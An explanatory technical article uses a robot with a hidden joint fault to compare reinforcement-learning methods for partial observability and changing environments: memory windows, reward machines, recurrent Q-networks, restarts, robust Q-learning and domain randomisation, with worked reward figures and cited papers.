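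This works only because the exploration is periodic too. If the robot tosses a coin at every step, *a* has an average reward of 0.5 on both odd and even steps, so *a* has the higher value in both tables and the greedy policy gets no reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that the tables converge, and they bound the loss, but the limit depends on the behaviour policy. In their six-state example with period 2, three behaviour policies led to greedy policies with values of 6.79, 1.06 and 0.53. The best possible value with that period is 6.79, and the best without a clock is 2.63. They have no general rule for choosing a good behaviour policy.

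A longer period is not always better. In another of their problems, the best policy has a value of 4.02 without a clock, 7.48 with period 3, 6.18 with period 4 and 8.81 with period 5, compared with 10 for a learner with full memory. With period *L*, each table also receives only one update every *L* steps.

### Remembering only what matters

The robot needs a different kind of memory to handle the worn joint, which slips on every one-trip load after the first 300. With a window that holds only the latest load, the robot would drop a load, switch to two trips, and lose its record of the drop after one safe delivery. A longer window would delay that loss but not prevent it.

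A machine with two states would be enough. It starts in "no slip since the last service", moves to "slip since the last service" when a load falls, and returns when somebody services the arm. If the robot adds this machine's state to its own, it can make one trip in the first state and two in the second. Over 1,000 loads it averages 1.29 per load, compared with 1.30 for a robot that could see the wear and −6.4 for the frozen policy.

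Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced such automata in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. A reward machine changes state when certain events happen, and its state determines which reward function applies. If the programmer writes the machine, the learner can work out what reward each experience would have earned in every machine state and update its value estimates for all those states at once. Tabular Q-learning then converges to an optimal policy if the observation and the machine's state together are Markov.

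If nobody knows what the reward depends on, the learner has to learn the machine from its data. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if its state and the current observation predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. An optimal policy that uses a perfect machine is optimal for the original problem. Their method searches for a small machine that fits recorded experience, but somebody still has to list the events the machine can react to. Also, if no load was dropped in the recorded experience, nothing in the data would lead the search to include the second state.

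The idea of learning a memory is older than reward machines. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) describes a learner that builds a predictive model to keep track of things it cannot currently see, such as a battery charger behind a robot.

### Recurrent Q-networks

A recurrent network learns to summarize the past in a fixed-size list of numbers, which it updates with each new observation, so its memory has no fixed time limit. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) replaced one layer of DQN with such a network. The modified DQN received only one frame at a time, but it matched the original on standard Atari games and on versions with a flickering screen. During training, it had no systematic advantage over stacking the same number of past frames, but it adapted better when the quality of the observations changed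 after training.

Recurrent Q-networks have no convergence guarantee comparable to the one for windows. As Sinha and colleagues point out, the network's summary of the history is generally not Markov. The summary also changes during training, which the analyses of fixed agent states do not cover.

Any form of memory prevents the failure under reduced exploration if it holds what the reward depends on. This applies to the joint that overheats with use as well as the tiring action, because the joint's temperature can be inferred from a record of recent loads. Memory helps with a shift in a hidden variable only if training included the conditions before and after the shift and recent outcomes distinguish them. For wear, some training episodes must also go past the limit. In the simulator with 200-choice episodes, the robot would never enter the "slip" state, so its Q-values there would stay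 at their starting values. Memory does not prevent the network collapse caused by continued weight changes, but a trained recurrent network can respond to a hidden condition with its weights frozen, which avoids that problem after deployment.

### Continuing to learn

A learner that keeps updating can follow a hidden variable without identifying it. In the hidden-fault example, the average reward for one trip falls from 1.76 to −0.4 when the fault probability rises from 2% to 20%, while two trips always earn 1. The constant step size determines how soon the robot notices:

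| Step size | Standard deviation of the estimate before the shift | Drops in a row that make the robot switch | One-trip choices before it switches after the shift | Reward lost compared with two trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 67 | 433 | 607 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 7 | 43 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

(The last two columns use the expected estimate, and the third starts from its average before the shift.)

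For small step sizes, the noise is proportional to the square root of the step size, and the delay is inversely proportional to the step size. Recovering four times as fast therefore doubles the noise. Choosing a good step size requires some idea of how often the world changes, which is usually unknown.

A continuing learner takes much longer to return to the risky action than to abandon it, because it rarely tries an action it avoids. Suppose the loose joint lasts until the estimate falls to −0.4, and then somebody repairs it. With a step size of 0.01, the estimate needs about 104 one-trip loads to climb back above 1. The robot now prefers two trips and tries one trip on only 5% of its choices, so this takes about 2,080 choices.

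Restarting the average also discards old data. If the robot restarts a plain average every 500 one-trip loads, a shift can mislead it for at most about 176 loads on average, compared with 5,430 when the shift comes after 10,000 choices without a restart. But after each restart, the robot has to learn about both actions again from a few noisy rewards.

The best interval depends on how much the world changes. Suppose the average rewards drift by a total of *V* over *T* steps, and the learner restarts every *W* steps. Estimates from *W* samples have errors of about 1/√*W*, which cost about *T*/√*W* in total. Outdated data within each block cost at most about *VW*. The sum is smallest when *W* is about (*T*/*V*)^(2/3), which gives a total loss of the order of

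$$V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

With a million steps and *V* = 1, the learner should restart about every 10,000 steps, and it loses about 0.01 per step. If the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, so does the total loss, and the loss per step never shrinks. *Near-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Episodic MDPs* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound with these exponents for RestartQ-UCB, a version of Q-learning that restarts on a schedule and adds a reward bonus for exploring. The bound compares the learner with one that always follows the best policy for the current environment. The paper also proves that no algorithm can achieve better exponents.

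If the same conditions keep coming back, a restart discards knowledge the robot could reuse. It could instead keep one Q-table for a sound joint and one for a loose joint, and use a change-point test to choose between them. A cumulative-sum test with the earlier threshold takes about 31 one-trip loads to detect that the joint has come loose. It takes about 60 to detect that the joint is sound again, or about 1,200 choices if the robot tries one-trip loads 5% of the time. That is faster than relearning with a step size of 0.01, but it still depends on those rare trials. Each table also learns from only part of the data, and a false alarm makes the robot switch to the wrong table.

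One experiment supports keeping both a slow and a fast estimate, although it concerns the memory of self-improving agents rather than Q-tables. *RoMeRL* (2026) compared two-slot memories in a toy problem where temporary changes interrupt a stable situation. Relative to two slow slots, two fast slots reduced cumulative regret by 23% and the delay in adapting by 44%. One slow and one fast slot reduced regret by 31% and the delay by 42%.

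Continued learning limits the damage from a shift or wear, but only after some damage has occurred. With a step size of 0.01, the robot drops nine loads before it stops relying on the worn joint. If the first failure is final, as when a robot falls down the stairs, continued learning can't help.

Restarts and constant step sizes also do not solve the tiring-action problem, because they suit an environment that changes by itself, but here the learner's own choices cause the change. A deep learner that keeps adapting also keeps changing its weights, which exposes it to the late collapses that freezing the policy would prevent.

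### Planning for the worst case

Robust Q-learning looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over a set of possible environments. Its Bellman operator takes the lowest expected value over the set in place of the expected value under one set of probabilities:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The learner must prepare for the worst environment in a set, but it receives data only from the one it is in. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) solves this by altering the data. The set contains all transition probabilities within a total variation distance σ of the true ones. The worst case moves probability from the most valuable next states to a bad one, so the algorithm sometimes replaces a valuable next state with a fixed bad one before it updates. In the hidden-fault example,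 we can make "dishes broken" a possible next state. To guard against a fault probability of 20% when the true one is 2%, we set σ = 0.18, so the learner treats 18 out of every 98 safe deliveries as drops.

This does not increase the amount of data that the theory requires. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, Jiao and Li's bound on the number of steps is

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}} + \frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

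where μ_min is the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair and *t*_mix is the time the process takes to forget its starting point. With σ = 0, this matches the bound they cite for ordinary Q-learning. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the first term is 20 times smaller. A learner that always allows for a 20% chance of the worst outcome has less to gain from distant rewards, so its values vary less between states.

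Earlier results were much weaker. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such bound for a method that does not model the environment. The method requires a simulator, and the bound grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest transition probability, a factor of about 16 billion if that probability is 2%. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a simulator but proved only that the method converges eventually. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) bounds the error after a finite time for every γ below 1, for linear function approximation. These three papers and Jiao and Li's do not all measure the distance between environments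 in the same way, so their bounds are not strictly comparable.

A programmer with particular scenarios in mind can list them instead of choosing a distance. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (Sester and Decker, 2024) proves convergence for such a list, but the learner needs a separate simulator for every scenario, so data from the real environment alone is not enough. The worst case may also change from one step to the next, so a list containing fault probabilities of 2% and 20% gives the same Q-values as the whole range between them. The proof does not establish that the real environment is on the list.

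### What caution costs

If the fault probability can be as high as 20%, the worst-case average reward for one trip is −0.4, so the robust robot always makes two trips. Compared with the frozen one-trip policy, it earns 0.76 less per choice while the probability is 2% and 1.4 more while it is 20%. It therefore earns more overall only if the joint is loose more than about 35% of the time.

The robust robot compares less favourably with a robot that keeps learning. With a step size of 0.01, the learning robot loses about 60 in reward each time the joint comes loose. The robust robot gives up the same amount over 79 choices with a sound joint, so, leaving aside exploratory loads, it earns more only if the joint comes loose more often than once every 79 such choices. However, it also protects against the first failure. If a dropped load could injure somebody, average reward would be the wrong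 basis for comparison.

A robust policy can stay frozen after deployment, so late changes to a network cannot ruin it. It also handles a shift of any speed within the chosen set. To cover a worn-out joint, however, the set must include a fault probability of 1, so the robot makes two trips from the start and gives up a reward of 1 on each of the first 300 loads. With the overheating joint, whose fault probability never exceeds 10%, always making two trips earns 1 per choice. The frozen one-trip policy earns 0.8 without exploration, but making one trip on about 42% of choices would earn 1.21. The robust policy can still fail if conditions fall outside the set, for instance because its designers did not consider wear.

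### Training on varied faults

A programmer who has a simulator can also use domain randomisation, which means varying the hidden variable during training. For a memoryless Q-learner, this only changes the average it learns for each action. If a tenth of the training episodes have a fault probability of 20% and the rest have 2%, one trip averages 1.54 and the robot still prefers it. If half the episodes have the 20% probability, one trip averages 0.68 and the robot switches to two trips. Domain randomisation therefore doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst case, because the policy depends on how often the programmer includes each fault probability.

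Varied training becomes more useful when the robot has a memory. Suppose each episode lasts 200 loads, and the fault probability is fixed at 2% in half of the episodes and 20% in the others. A robot with memory could learn to make one trip per load until it has dropped two loads, then two trips per load for the rest of the episode.

| Policy | Average at 2% | Average at 20% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
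| Always one trip | 1.76 | −0.40 | 0.68 |
| Always two trips | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One trip until the second drop | 1.36 | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| Knows the fault probability | 1.76 | 1.00 | 1.38 |

The rule performs slightly worse than caution when the joint is loose and much better when it is sound. It needs no updates after training, so the robot adapts with a frozen policy. However, the rule depends on the simulator covering the faults that occur in reality, and the robot must still drop a load or two to find out whether the joint is loose.

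### The 2026 comparisons

Several experiments from 2026 test parts of this combination, mostly with methods other than tabular Q-learning. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) trained agents with several kinds of memory to adapt to new tasks without changing their weights. In a T-maze, agents with every kind of memory reached the goal indicated by the cue. The agent without memory always turned the same way, so it succeeded only when the cue pointed there. In a task where the agent had to find a key and then a door, the success rate with every kind of memory rose from about 15% on the first attempt to above 80% on the ninth, while the agent without memory hardly improved.

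Another approach explicitly estimates the hidden parameter and gives the estimate to the policy. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) varied physical parameters such as gravity, length and mass, and measured how far each agent fell short of one given the true values. Recurrent estimators did better than a feed-forward network with five times as many parameters. *METTA* (2026) reports that a method whose memory adapts during use generalised substantially better to unfamiliar tasks than RL², an earlier method that relies on a recurrent network for all adaptation.

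These experiments compare memories or estimators with one another. None uses the same task and amount of data to compare a recurrent learner, one that keeps updating, and one trained for the worst case. The hidden-fault calculations suggest that the ranking would depend on how often the fault changes and how bad the first failure is, so a test at a single rate of change would give little evidence about which method is better in general.

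Such a test would also need to check that the hidden variable is really hidden. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) describes a grid world with a hidden wind that pushes the agent towards one wall after every move. The wind varies between episodes, but an agent that is usually next to the left wall can tell from its position which way the wind blows, without using memory. The paper recommends measuring how much the hidden parameter adds to predictions in the states that an agent actually visits, before attributing the agent's success or failure to its memory.
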